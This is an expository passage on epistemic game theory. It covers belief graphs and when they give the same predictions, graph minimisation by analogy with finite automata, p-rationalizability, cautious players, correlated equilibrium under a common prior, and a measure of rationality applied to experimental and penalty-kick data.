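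Gal and Pfeffer have to specify how an agent behaves when it does not choose a best reply, and they solve for an equilibrium. This gives exact figures. In the example of the experts, Alice orders a steal with probability 0.56 when her team leads. Shi and Naumov's approach is still new in combining two features. It derives the set of actions each player might take only from who trusts whom to be rational, without such a rule or probabilities, and it does not assume that any player guesses another's choice correctly.

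In a belief graph, the players still agree on the game itself. Ann may doubt that Carol will pursue her preferences sensibly, but she is certain what those preferences are and which actions Carol has. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), by contrast, players may hold conflicting beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs, but their rationality is common knowledge. Neither model covers both kinds of error together, although an adult who misjudges a child may easily be wrong about both how well the child reasons and what the child wants.

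## When two belief graphs give the same predictions

In the guessing game, the real Ann could name 1 to 5 whether Carol was irrational, aware that the adults underrated her, or unaware of it. Carol could name only 1 both when everyone trusted her and when she wrongly thought they did. In both cases, the predictions would agree in any game. Shi and Naumov prove that the same actions survive at two nodes in every game exactly when the same belief sequences start from both. A belief sequence is the list of names along a path of arrows, such as "Carol, Ann, Bob". In all three of Ann's situations, the sequences that start from the real Ann contain only her name and Bob's, alternating, so the prediction for her is the same.

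The theorem tells a theorist which differences between belief graphs to ignore. It also leads to a procedure for removing redundant nodes.

### Why the same sequences give the same actions

The proof shows, round by round, that if two nodes share every belief sequence of up to *i* names, the same actions survive at both after *i* rounds. In the first round, the two nodes share a one-name sequence, so they represent the same agent. None of the other agents' actions have been eliminated yet, so both nodes lose the same actions.

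For a later round, such as the fifth, suppose the two nodes share every sequence of up to five names. The two-name sequences list the people Ann trusts, so both nodes have arrows to the same people. If Bob is one of them, removing Ann's name from the sequences that begin "Ann, Bob" leaves the sequences that start from the Bob she imagines. The two Bobs therefore share every sequence of up to four names and, by the previous step of the proof, have the same actions left after four rounds. This holds for everyone Ann trusts, and at both nodes anyone she doesn't trust may take any action. The same combinations of choices are therefore possible at both nodes, and the fifth round eliminates the same actions from each. Since elimination stops after finitely many rounds, the final sets are also the same.

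This argument depends on the rule that a node has at most one arrow to each name. Suppose Ann could imagine two Bobs, one who trusts only Carol and one who trusts only a fourth player, Dan. Her belief sequences would be the same as if she imagined a single Bob who trusts both. But the single Bob can rule out more actions than either of the two, so the same sequences could lead to different predictions.

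### A game that separates different beliefs

For the other direction, Shi and Naumov need a game that gives different predictions for any two nodes with different belief sequences. In the game they construct, each agent either quits, which earns 0, or names a sequence of at most *k* agents, where *k* is fixed. The sequence must begin with the agent's own name, and no name may appear twice in a row. The agent earns 1 if the sequence without its first name is exactly what another agent named, and −1 otherwise.

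With three players and a maximum length of two, Ann has four actions:

| Ann's action | When it earns 1 | When the theorist deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Never; it always earns 0 | Never |
| "Ann" | Never | Round 1 |
| "Ann, Bob" | Bob names "Bob" | Round 2, if Ann believes Bob rational |
| "Ann, Carol" | Carol names "Carol" | Round 2, if Ann believes Carol rational |

Ann always loses a point if she names only "Ann", because nothing follows her name and nobody can name an empty sequence. Quitting is better, so a rational Ann never names only "Ann", and likewise a rational Carol never names only "Carol". If Ann believes Carol is rational, she is certain that "Ann, Carol" would lose, so quitting beats it. If she does not, she can think Carol might name only "Carol", in which case "Ann, Carol" would earn the highest payoff in the game. "Ann, Carol" therefore survives exactly when Ann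 has no arrow to Carol.

A maximum length of three can separate the aware Carol from the unaware one, but a maximum of two cannot, since both believe that Ann and Bob are rational. With a maximum of three, the aware Carol can hope to win with "Carol, Ann, Carol", because she believes that Ann does not trust her and so might name "Ann, Carol". The unaware Carol is certain that Ann would not name "Ann, Carol", so she can only quit.

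In general, after round *i* the theorist has deleted from each node exactly the belief sequences of up to *i* names that start there, within the game's maximum length. A sequence that begins with Ann and continues with Bob loses for certain only if Bob will not name the part that starts with him. If Ann has no arrow to Bob, he might name anything, so her sequence survives. If she has one, Bob will not name his part exactly when it is a belief sequence of his that the theorist deleted in an earlier round, and Ann's whole sequence is then a belief sequence too. So if two nodes differ in some sequence of *k* names, the game with maximum length *k* leaves them with different actions.

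The published elimination does not consider mixtures of actions, but this theorem would still hold if it did. Every sequence deleted in the test game is dominated by the single action of quitting. Every surviving sequence earns 1 against some combination the node allows, and no mixture can earn more than that. Quitting survives because the others may all quit, in which case naming any sequence loses a point. The elimination would therefore delete exactly the same actions with mixtures allowed. The round-by-round proof also carries over, since it requires only that an agent's deletions depend on the combinations of choices the agent faces.

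Two belief graphs that give different predictions can still lead to the same behaviour, because Ann may quit regardless of what she believes. If she is rational and names "Ann, Carol", an observer can infer that she does not believe Carol is rational, but if she quits, the observer learns nothing about her beliefs. The test game is useful for proving the theorem but would be a poor way to find out what people believe.

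### From players to whole graphs

Shi and Naumov call two belief graphs equivalent if they give every player the same prediction in every game. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when the same players are rational in both and each of those players has the same belief sequences in both. If Ann is rational in only one graph, the predictions for her differ in a game where each player chooses 0 or 1 and 1 is always better. She chooses 1 in the graph where she is rational, but may choose either in the other.

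We only need to compare the real players' sequences. Every imagined agent lies on a path from a real player, so its sequences are endings of that player's sequences. If the real players' beliefs match, the two graphs therefore contain the same imagined beliefs, though one may contain more copies of them.

### Removing redundant nodes by hand

Duplicate nodes arise easily when a theorist asks each player separately about their beliefs. Suppose the three players give these accounts:

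| Who was asked | Arrows in the account | Real player in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann ⇄ Bob | Ann |
| Bob | Ann ⇄ Bob | Bob |
| Carol | Ann ⇄ Bob, Carol → Ann, Carol → Bob | Carol |

Together the accounts have seven nodes: three Anns, three Bobs and one Carol. To shrink the graph, the theorist first groups the nodes by name, then checks whether the nodes in each group have arrows to the same groups. Every Ann node points only to the Bob group, and every Bob node points only to the Ann group. Carol is alone in her group, so no group needs splitting. The theorist then merges each group into one node, keeps the arrows between groups, and marks a merged node as real if it contains a real player's node. The result is the three-node graph for the Carol who knows she is underrated. The Ann in Carol's account can share a node with the real Ann because they have the same beliefs.

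The graph for the unaware Carol has five nodes: the real Ann and Bob, Carol, and the Ann and Bob she imagines. Grouping the nodes by name pairs the two Anns and the two Bobs. But the real Ann has an arrow only to the Bob group, while the imagined Ann also has one to Carol, so the theorist splits the Anns. The Bobs split for the same reason. Each node is then alone in its group, so the graph cannot shrink.

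Some differences appear only after more than one check. Suppose Ann believes that Bob and Carol are both rational but thinks that Carol trusts nobody. She also thinks that Bob believes all three of them trust one another. Her beliefs take five nodes: her own, the distrustful Carol, Bob, and the Ann and Carol whom Bob imagines. The two Anns look alike at first, because each trusts a Bob and a Carol. The first check splits only the Carols, since one has arrows and the other has none. The second check splits the Anns, because their arrows now lead to different Carol groups. Each check covers belief sequences one name longer than the last, and the theorist stops when a check splits nothing.

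The resulting graph is the smallest graph equivalent to the original, and any other equivalent graph of that size differs only in how its nodes are drawn. Each round of elimination takes work proportional to the number of nodes, so a smaller graph saves effort each time the theorist applies it to a new game.

### The link to finite automata

Computer scientists solve almost the same problem for finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton has states joined by arrows labelled with letters, with at most one arrow per letter leaving each state. It accepts a word if the word's letters lead from the starting state to a state marked as final. *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) treats two states as equivalent if the same words lead from them to final states, and merging equivalent states gives the unique smallest automaton. A belief graph fits this description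 if each arrow is labelled with the name of the agent it leads to and every node counts as final. The words are then belief sequences without their first name, which is why the procedure starts by grouping nodes by name. The rule that Ann has only one picture of Bob makes the automaton deterministic. Automata without that restriction need not have a unique smallest form, as Berstel and colleagues note.

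With *A* agents and *N* nodes, Shi and Naumov's procedure needs at most *N* rounds, and its running time grows no faster than *A* × *N*² × log *N*. They say John Hopcroft's algorithm for automata helped inspire it, but their repeated checking of all the groups is closer to an older method by Edward Moore. According to Berstel and colleagues, Moore's method takes time proportional to *A* × *N*² in the worst case, and Hopcroft's takes *A* × *N* × log *N*. Others have extended Hopcroft's algorithm to automata with missing arrows, which belief graphs usually have, so a faster version for belief graphs should be possible, though it would make no practical difference for seven nodes.

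A similar procedure works for type structures, where beliefs have probabilities. Perea and Kets (2016), in *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?*, start with all of a player's types in one group. In each round, they separate types that assign different probabilities to combinations of the basic facts and the other players' current groups. After *n* rounds, two types share a group exactly when they have the same beliefs up to order *n*. To compare types from two different structures, they combine the structures and run the procedure on the result. If the same players are rational in two belief graphs, the theorist can compare the graphs in the same way, by combining them and grouping their nodes. The graphs are equivalent exactly when each rational player's two real nodes finish in the same group.

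### Which beliefs to ask about

To make predictions that hold in every game, a theorist has to find out who is rational and which belief sequences each rational player holds. Each of these sequences might matter, because a difference in just one changes the prediction in the test game. But if Ann does not believe Carol is rational, the theorist can ignore what Ann thinks Carol believes. The theorist can also ignore irrational players' beliefs, and does not need to check whether the rational players' beliefs are true.

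The number of questions can still grow quickly. With three players, checking every sequence of two to five names for a fully trusting Ann takes 30 questions. But if the candidate graphs have *N* nodes in total, sequences of up to *N* names are enough to tell them apart, because the grouping procedure finishes within *N* rounds.

For a single game, the first few orders of belief are sometimes enough, but not always. In the guessing game, a player who holds every possible belief sequence of up to five names can choose only 1, and further beliefs cannot change that. But suppose that Ann and Bob trust each other and Carol, and commonly believe that Carol trusts nobody. A rational Carol may then name any number up to 7. The elimination stops with Ann and Bob at 1 to 4, because if one of them names 4 and Carol names 7, the other's best choice is the number closest to a third of 4 + 7, or 3⅔, which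 is 4.

Now suppose Ann's beliefs change only at the far end of a chain of a hundred arrows, which alternates between imagined Bobs and Anns. The last Ann in the chain believes that all three players trust one another, so she names 1. For the Bob who imagines her, the highest possible target is a third of 1 + 7, or 2⅔, so he can go no higher than 3. For the Ann who imagines him, the highest target is 3⅓, which also limits her to 3. The same limit applies to each earlier Bob and Ann, back to the real Ann, who loses 4 in the 103rd round. No real person would be expected to hold such beliefs, but they show that no fixed number of orders of belief is always enough, even in this small game.

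The same thing happens when players are uncertain about payoffs instead of rationality. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) describe a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and want to match. The exception is a bad state, in which *b* is better for each player whatever the other does. Type 0 is certain that the state is bad. Every later type is certain that the state is good and that the other player is one type lower. Type 0 gives up *a* in the first round, type 1 in the second, and type 100 in the 101st.

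Gossner and Veiel also report a 2007 result by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris that parallels the theorem for belief graphs. Under common belief in rationality, two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game exactly when they have the same full hierarchy of beliefs. For one fixed finite game, Gossner and Veiel show that a much smaller description is enough, the list of actions that survive each round of elimination. The final set alone may not be enough. In *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (2026), they give an example in which a series of deletions leaves every type with the same final set. If a theorist groups types by that set alone and repeats the elimination, some of the deleted actions survive, because the grouping has removed the differences that led to those deletions.

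Extra trust in a belief graph never widens a prediction. A theorist interested in one game can therefore run the elimination twice after any number of questions, once with none of the unconfirmed arrows and once with all the arrows that the answers so far allow. If the two runs leave a player with the same actions, further questions cannot change that player's prediction. In the example with the distrustful Carol, the runs never agree, however many questions Ann answers about the chain. But after the first few orders, they differ only over whether she might name 4.

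## Belief in rationality held with less than certainty

A belief graph cannot show that Ann is 95% sure Bob is rational. By stating the belief as a probability instead, the theorist can work out which actions make sense for a player who is at least that sure the others are rational.

### p-belief and common p-belief

Ann *p*-believes something if she gives it probability at least *p*. If she is 95% sure that Bob is rational, she 0.9-believes it but does not 0.99-believe it. So far, "belief" has meant 1-belief. Requiring only 0-belief imposes no restriction, since every probability is at least 0.

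*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) brought the idea into game theory. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on at every order. Monderer and Samet also found an equivalent condition that doesn't require checking every order. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone *p*-believes it. An event *E* is common *p*-belief exactly when some *p*-evident event *F* has happened and everyone *p*-believes *E* whenever *F* happens.

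Suppose a loudspeaker on a noisy platform announces that the train is late, and whenever everyone hears it, each passenger is at least 95% sure that everyone did. The event "everyone heard" is then 0.95-evident. If hearing the announcement also makes each passenger at least 95% sure that the train is late, then whenever everyone hears it, it is common 0.95-belief that the train is late. Each passenger is at least 95% sure that everyone heard, and so at least 95% sure that everyone is at least 95% sure the train is late. The same reasoning applies at every higher order.

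If Ann is certain of each of two things, she is certain of both together, but if she gives each probability 0.9, she may give the pair only 0.8. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows the consequences of this by comparing common *p*-belief with a chain in which Ann *p*-believes an event, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes that she does, and so on, with a matching chain for Bob. When *p* is 1, the chains amount to common belief. When *p* is below 1, they can be far weaker than common *p*-belief, because they never require a belief about what *both* players think. Morris constructs cases in which the chains almost always hold at *p* = 0.99 but the event is never common *p*-belief, even at *p* = 0.51.

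To predict play, the theorist needs to know how confident Ann is that all the conditions hold together, namely that Bob is rational, that he *p*-believes she is, and so on. Definitions like Dekel and Siniscalchi's require her, at each order, to *p*-believe that Bob meets all the earlier conditions at once. Her doubts across all orders can then total at most 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the chance that Bob is irrational, the chance that he is rational but doesn't *p*-believe she is, and the chance that he fails only at some higher order can add up to no more than 10%. The economist Tilman Börgers also used a definition of this kind, and Morris notes that it gives nearly the same results as Monderer and Samet's when *p* is close to 1.

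There are other measures of closeness to common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) defines one for arbitrary probability spaces. Work on rationality in games mostly uses *p*-belief.

### p-rationalizability

The elimination process changes only after the first round, which still keeps each player's justifiable actions. In every later round, an action survives if it is a best reply to some conjecture that gives probability *at least p* to the other players choosing from their surviving actions. The remaining probability may go to any of their actions, including deleted ones. An action that survives every round is *p*-rationalizable.

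The players are still fully rational, but they are less certain that others are. At *p* = 0 the later rounds delete nothing, so the prediction is the set of justifiable actions. At *p* = 1 it is the set of rationalizable actions. Raising *p* rules out conjectures, so it can shrink the prediction but never widen it.

With several opponents, *p* applies to the belief that all of them are rational. If Ann has ten opponents and is 95% sure of each one's rationality separately, she may be only 50% sure that all ten are rational, because the ten 5% chances of irrationality add up to 50% if she believes that no two opponents are irrational at once.

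Hu (2007), in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*, proved that common *p*-belief in rationality leads to *p*-rationalizable choices. *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2015) credits him with the full characterisation, in which the *p*-rationalizable actions are exactly those consistent with rationality and common *p*-belief in rationality. The proof that these conditions imply *p*-rationalizable actions proceeds round by round. A rational Ann chooses a best reply to her conjecture, which assigns probability at least *p* to Bob meeting all the conditions of the previous round and therefore choosing one of his surviving actions. The proof of the converse constructs a type for each surviving action, as in the construction for belief graphs, with a conjecture that supports the action.

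In the five-number undercutting game, the first round deletes 5 at every *p*. Ann can rationally name 4 only if she gives a probability of at least a quarter to Bob's naming 5, so 4 survives the second round whenever *p* is three quarters or less. Deletion then stops, and the prediction stays at 1 to 4. If *p* is above three quarters, 4 is deleted. To name 3 in the next round, Ann would have to think Bob at least as likely to name 4 as to name 3, and at least as likely to name 4 as to name 1 or 2. But she now gives more than three quarters to his naming 1, 2 or 3, so either 3 has more than three eighths or 1 and 2 together do, while 4 has less than a quarter. So 3 is deleted, and 2 follows for a similar reason. The prediction therefore jumps from four numbers to one as *p* passes three quarters.

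A larger version of the game demands more confidence. With *n* numbers, the second-highest survives if Ann can give the highest a probability of 1/(*n* − 1), so the elimination gets past it only when *p* exceeds (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1):

| Numbers available | Confidence that *p* must exceed for the prediction to be 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 8/9 |
| 100 | 98/99 |

The hundred-number version thus takes about 99% confidence as well as 98 orders of belief.

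### How payoffs set the confidence a prediction needs

Consider a game in which Bob's action *L* strictly dominates his *R*. Ann's payoffs are these:

| Ann chooses | Bob chooses *L* | Bob chooses *R* |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | −9 |
| *B* | 0 | 0 |

A rational Bob chooses *L*. If Ann is certain that he is rational, *T* is her only best reply, so rationalizability predicts *T* and *L*. But if she gives *L* probability *q*, *T* earns her *q* − 9(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 9, on average. This exceeds the zero she gets from *B* only when *q* is above 0.9. If Ann is exactly 90% sure that Bob is rational, she may assign the other 10% to *R*, and *B* is then as good as *T*. So *B* is *p*-rationalizable for every *p* up to and including 0.9, and it can be deleted only for larger *p*.

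The 0.9 threshold depends on the ratio of Ann's possible loss to her possible gain. If she lost 1 from *R*, any confidence above one half would be enough. If she lost 99, she would need more than 99%. Multiplying all her payoffs by a hundred leaves the ratio, and so the threshold, unchanged. Ann's choice may therefore be predictable in one game but not in another, even if she is 95% sure in both that Bob is rational. If she is rational and chooses *B* in the original game, she must assign at least a 10% probability to Bob acting irrationally.

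In a longer chain of reasoning, the step that requires the highest probability can prevent predictions at every later step. Suppose Carol can bet on Ann's choice. If she bets, she wins 1 when Ann chooses *T* and loses 1 when Ann chooses *B*, and if she stays out, she gets 0. She therefore needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure of *T* to bet. If *p* is 0.8, Carol is at least 80% sure that Ann is rational and that Ann is at least 80% sure Bob is rational. But Ann may still choose *B* under those conditions, so the theorist cannot predict Carol's bet until *p* passes 0.9. This is partly a result of using one *p* for every belief, since 0.9 matters only for Ann's belief about Bob. Germano and colleagues let the probability differ from one order of belief to the next.

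### What happens as p rises to 1

In any finite game, some level of confidence short of certainty gives exactly the rationalizable actions. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, state this as a robustness result for rationalizability. It holds because a strictly dominated action does worse than some mixture by a positive margin. If the mixture beats the action by at least *g* against every combination of surviving actions, and does worse than it by at most *d* against anything else, then under a conjecture that gives the surviving combinations at least *p*, the mixture is better on average when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, that is, when *p* exceeds *d*/(*g* + *d*). In Ann's game with *T* and *B*, *g* is 1 and *d* is 9, so the threshold is nine tenths. In the undercutting game, an even mixture of 1, 2 and 3 beats 4 by a third against the numbers up to 4 and does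 worse by 1 against 5, so the threshold is three quarters. A finite game has finitely many deletions, so it has a largest threshold, and any *p* above that leads to the same deletions as *p* = 1.

The threshold depends on the game, and no single *p* below 1 works for all games. Any such value fails if Ann's payoff from *R* is low enough.

When a game has infinitely many actions, rationalizability and *p*-rationalizability may give different predictions at every *p* below 1. Suppose Ann has to forecast the probability that Bob will choose *R*. If she names *x*, she loses *x*² when he chooses *L* and (1 − *x*)² when he chooses *R*, so her best forecast is the probability she believes. Since *R* is dominated, the only rationalizable forecast is 0, whereas every forecast from 0 to 1 − *p* is *p*-rationalizable. This range shrinks to {0} as *p* approaches 1. Hu proves that this convergence holds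 for games with compact strategy sets. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, like all prices from 0 to 100.

Some such condition is necessary. Suppose Bob has infinitely many actions *R*1, *R*2, *R*3, ..., all strictly dominated by *L*, and Ann loses *n* by playing *T* when Bob chooses *Rn*. However small the probability she gives to Bob being irrational, she can put it on an *Rn* with *n* large enough to justify *B*. So *B* survives at every *p* below 1 and is eliminated only at *p* = 1. This can't happen with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, because Ann's possible loss then has a maximum.

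### Cautious players

Rationalizability sometimes keeps an action only because a player might be completely certain of something. Change Bob's payoffs in the earlier game so that *L* no longer beats *R* in every case (Ann's payoff comes first):

| | Bob chooses *L* | Bob chooses *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses *T* | 1, 1 | −9, 1 |
| Ann chooses *B* | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob's actions now give him the same payoff if Ann chooses *T*, and *L* is better if she chooses *B*. *R* is therefore a best reply only if Bob is certain of *T*, but that is enough for *R* to survive. Ann can then justify *B* by the possibility that Bob chooses *R*, and *T* is her best reply to *L*, so all four combinations are rationalizable.

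A player is cautious if their conjecture gives positive probability to every combination of the others' actions. If Bob is cautious, he cannot rule out *B*, so he strictly prefers *L*. If Ann is more than 90% sure that Bob is rational and cautious, she chooses *T*. This reduces the predicted outcomes from four to one, *T* with *L*.

Bob's *R* is weakly dominated, since *L* is never worse and sometimes better. As Dekel and Siniscalchi explain, an action is a best reply to some cautious conjecture exactly when no action or mixture weakly dominates it. Assuming common belief that everyone is rational and cautious leads to a contradiction, because a cautious Ann gives some probability to *R*, which a rational, cautious Bob never chooses. She therefore cannot be certain that he is rational and cautious, but she can be 99.9% sure of it. Common *p*-belief with *p* just below 1 is thus compatible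 with caution.

If players are rational and cautious, and there is common *p*-belief in this for high enough *p*, they choose actions that survive the following procedure:

1. Delete every weakly dominated action, once, for all players.
2. In the game that remains, delete strictly dominated actions, and repeat until none is left.

Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed this procedure in 1990, and Börgers connected it with common *p*-belief in 1994. Dekel and Siniscalchi add that, in a complete type structure, every action that survives the procedure is consistent with the assumptions, so the assumptions support no sharper prediction.

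It may seem odd to use weak dominance once and then drop it. The reason is that small doubts about deleted actions can decide between actions that otherwise tie. Suppose Bob always earns 1 from *L* or *C* and 0 from *R*, and Ann's payoffs are these:

| Ann chooses | Bob chooses *L* | Bob chooses *C* | Bob chooses *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *D* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first step deletes *R*. Among the remaining actions, *U* weakly dominates *D*, because they tie against *L* and *U* does better against *C*. But Ann can be 98.5% sure that Bob will avoid *R* and still have good reason to choose *D*. If she assigns probability 98% to *L*, 0.5% to *C* and 1.5% to *R*, *D* has an expected payoff of 0.995 and *U* 0.985. However small her doubt about Bob's rationality, she can still prefer *D*, because she can think the mistake *R* more likely than the rational choice *C*. If an action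 is strictly dominated after the deletion, a small enough doubt cannot justify it, because the doubt changes expected payoffs too little to offset the definite loss.

Dekel and Fudenberg were instead worried about the repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions, and examined what happens when players are nearly certain of the payoffs. According to Dekel and Gul, repeated weak deletion, applied to all the games in which players have such slight doubts, allows everything that the two-step procedure allows in the original game. In the last example, repeated weak deletion removes *D* if Bob's payoffs are certain, but not if there is a tiny chance that Bob likes *R*. A theorist who is not sure that the players are certain of the payoffs therefore has no good reason to exclude *D*.

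Dekel and Siniscalchi find it unappealing that the *p* required for the *p*-belief result depends on the game, which partly tailors the assumption about beliefs to the payoffs. They also give a version that weakens rationality instead of belief. Each player may choose at random but gives any action that is not a best reply at most a small probability ε. Players can then be *certain* that everyone is rational in this looser sense and still regard every action as possible. In a complete type structure, the actions that players choose with probability above ε are the ones that survive the two steps. However, how small ε must be still depends on the game.

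Frick and Romm (2015), in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty*, show that when payoffs are themselves uncertain, the result depends on whether slight doubts about rationality and caution can occur together with slight changes in beliefs about the payoffs. The procedure still gives the right answer if they cannot, but if they can, players may generally choose actions that the procedure rules out, even when the changes are vanishingly small. Ruling out the combination is a substantive assumption, and it is hard to see why people's doubts should satisfy it.

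### Players who share a prior

Nothing so far has required Ann's opinion of Bob to be accurate. She may give his irrationality a 10% chance even if he has never made a mistake. One way to tie beliefs to facts is to assume that all players start from a common prior, a single probability distribution over possible states of the world. A state specifies each player's action and private information. Players' beliefs can then differ only because they have learned different things.

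With a common prior, full rationality leads to Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium. The concept can be described using a referee who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action is theirs. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating when the others follow their instructions. If π(*a*, *s*) is the probability that Ann is told *a* while the others are told *s*, then for every action *a* of hers and every alternative *b*, the sum over all *s* of π(*a*, *s*) × [Ann's payoff from *a* against *s* − her payoff from *b* against *s*] must be at least zero. The same must hold for every other player.

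In one game, (*T*, *L*) pays Ann 2 and Bob 1, (*B*, *R*) pays Ann 1 and Bob 2, and the other combinations pay nothing. A referee can produce a correlated equilibrium by tossing a coin to choose between (*T*, *L*) and (*B*, *R*) and telling each player their own action. Each player can then infer the other's action and does best by following the referee. The referee is only a way to describe the distribution of actions. Aumann proved in 1987 that if players have a common prior and are rational in every state, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium, whatever the source of their information.

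Germano and Zuazo-Garin show that replacing rationality in every state with common *p*-belief in rationality in every state does not allow for irrationality. In Aumann's framework, Ann knows her own action and beliefs, so she knows whether she is rational. In a state where she isn't, she gives probability zero to the event that *everyone* is rational, since everyone includes her. She therefore cannot *p*-believe it for any *p* above zero. If the assumption holds in every state, no state can contain an irrational player, so requiring 1% confidence is the same as requiring full rationality. *Bounded rationality and correlated equilibria*, the journal version of the paper, notes that this result does not depend on a common prior. It follows from players' knowledge of their own actions and beliefs and the requirement that the assumption hold in every state.

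Germano and Zuazo-Garin instead require each player, in every state, to *p*-believe that the other players are rational. They call this joint *p*-belief in rationality, or mutual *p*-belief in the journal version. Ann can be irrational in some states, as long as Bob never assigns this a probability above 1 − *p*. Under a common prior, if Bob assigns Ann's rationality a probability of at least *p* whatever he has learned, its prior probability is also at least *p*. In the states where Ann is rational, she assigns a probability of at least *p* to the others being rational, so the prior probability that everyone is rational is at least *p*². Without a common prior, joint *p*-belief would not restrict behaviour at all, even at *p* = 1, because players who are certain that everyone else is rational may themselves do anything.

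A distribution of play that can arise in this way is a *p*-rational outcome. To find all of them, Germano and Zuazo-Garin give each player two copies of every action, one for choices that must be rational and one for choices that need not be. A distribution over the doubled actions has to satisfy two sets of conditions:

- For each "rational" copy, the player cannot gain by switching to another action, exactly as in a correlated equilibrium.
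- For every copy of every action, the probability that all the others are using "rational" copies, given that the player is using this one, is at least *p*.

Adding the probabilities of the two copies of each action gives the distribution of observable play. All the conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities, so a computer can check them easily. At *p* = 0 the second set is empty and all the weight can go on the unrestricted copies, so every distribution of play qualifies. At *p* = 1 the unrestricted copies must have zero weight, so only the correlated equilibria remain. For *p* between 0 and 1, the set of distributions changes continuously with *p*. For any *p* below 1, it includes distributions in which every action sometimes occurs.

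Dekel and Gul report a related limit result. If players have a common prior under which the probability of rationality approaches 1, the distribution of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, with no separate assumption about higher-order beliefs. Without a common prior, near-certainty implies much less. In their example, two people are each almost certain that something is true, and each almost certain that the other is almost certain it is false.

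In one of Germano and Zuazo-Garin's examples, *T* is always better for Ann and *L* is always better for Bob, so the only correlated equilibrium is (*T*, *L*). The conditions then require Bob to choose *L* with probability at least *p* whichever action Ann takes, and Ann to choose *T* with probability at least *p* whichever action Bob takes. With *p* = 0.9, each may err independently one time in ten, in which case they play (*T*, *L*) with probability *p*² = 0.81.

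The same calculation shows a mistake in one of the paper's propositions. According to the proposition, when *p* is close enough to 1, combinations that include an action removed by repeated strict deletion have a total probability of at most 1 − *p*. In this example, their probability can be 19% when *p* is 0.9 and 9.75% when *p* is 0.95. The limit of 1 − *p* is correct for each player's eliminated actions separately, but the limit for combinations is 1 − *p*², which still goes to zero as *p* approaches 1.

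### Measuring rationality from observed play

Germano and Zuazo-Garin also propose a measure of how rational people's play was in a game. It is the largest *p* at which the observed frequencies of the action combinations are a *p*-rational outcome.

A laboratory game from an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues makes the calculation easy to follow. It has the following payoffs, with the row player's first, and the percentages show how often each combination occurred:

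| | *L* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 75, 51 (79.1%) | 42, 27 (6.6%) |
| *B* | 48, 80 (13.2%) | 89, 68 (1.1%) |

*L* strictly dominates *R*, and *T* is the best reply to *L*, but row players chose *B* 14.3% of the time. *B* is rational only for a row player who assigns *R* a probability of at least 27/74, or about 36%. Since *R* is never rational, a row player who is at least 86% sure that the column player is rational can assign it at most about 14%. All the choices of *B* therefore count as unrestricted. Column players face a rational row player 85.7% of the time, so the measure is about 0.86. Column players' errors are rarer, at 7.7%, and do not affect the measure.

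The measure is about 0.96 for penalty kicks in European professional football between 1995 and 2000, using data from the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. Kickers shot left 40% of the time and goalkeepers dived left 42% of the time, while the payoffs imply equilibrium rates of about 38% and 42%. Against kickers who shoot left 40% of the time, a goalkeeper saves 21% of shots by diving left and 20% by diving right, so diving right was very slightly too common. The measure reflects the worst case across a player's actions, so 0.96 does not mean that 4% of all choices were mistakes. In the distribution behind the figure, less than 2% of kicks involve a choice that has to count as unrestricted. Nearly all of these are dives to the right when the kicker shot left, and they occur on about 4% of shots to the left. Random variation also matters, since even players who followed the equilibrium perfectly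 would seldom match its exact frequencies in a finite sample.

The measure falls to about 0.7 in a game that the economist David Kreps devised. The first player chooses *T* or *B*, and the second player chooses one of four actions. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| Second player chooses | First player chooses *T* | First player chooses *B* |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | 200, 50 | 0, −250 |
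| *M* | 0, 45 | 10, −100 |
| *NN* | 10, 30 | 30, 30 |
| *R* | 20, −250 | 50, 40 |

About two thirds of the second players chose *NN*, which belongs to no Nash equilibrium. Germano and Zuazo-Garin present this as a departure from common knowledge of rationality, but *NN* was the best choice given how the first players played. About 68% of them chose *T*. Against that mixture, *L* loses 46 on average, *M* loses a little over 1, *R* does far worse than either, and *NN* earns a safe 30. The players who did not maximize their average payoff were the third of second players who chose *L* or *M*, and the third of first players who chose *B* although *T* would have earned them nearly three times as much on average.

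The paper also describes (*T*, *L*) as the only pure Nash equilibrium and the only outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality. But under the paper's payoffs, (*B*, *R*) is also an equilibrium. Each of the six actions is a best reply to some conjecture about the other player, so all six are rationalizable. Without a common prior, the observed play is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. The figure of 0.7 therefore does not distinguish poor choices from reasonable choices based on beliefs that didn't match.

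Germano and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with the game in which (*T*, *L*) and (*B*, *R*) are the two ways to coordinate. Suppose Ann always chooses *B* because she expects *R*, and Bob always chooses *L* because he expects *T*. Both are rational, and both may hold common belief in rationality. But rational players with a common prior cannot be persistently mistaken in this way, so the measure is 0. Germano and Zuazo-Garin therefore interpret the measure as a lower bound. A value of 0.7 means that at least 70% of each player's choices are *consistent* with maximising payoff.

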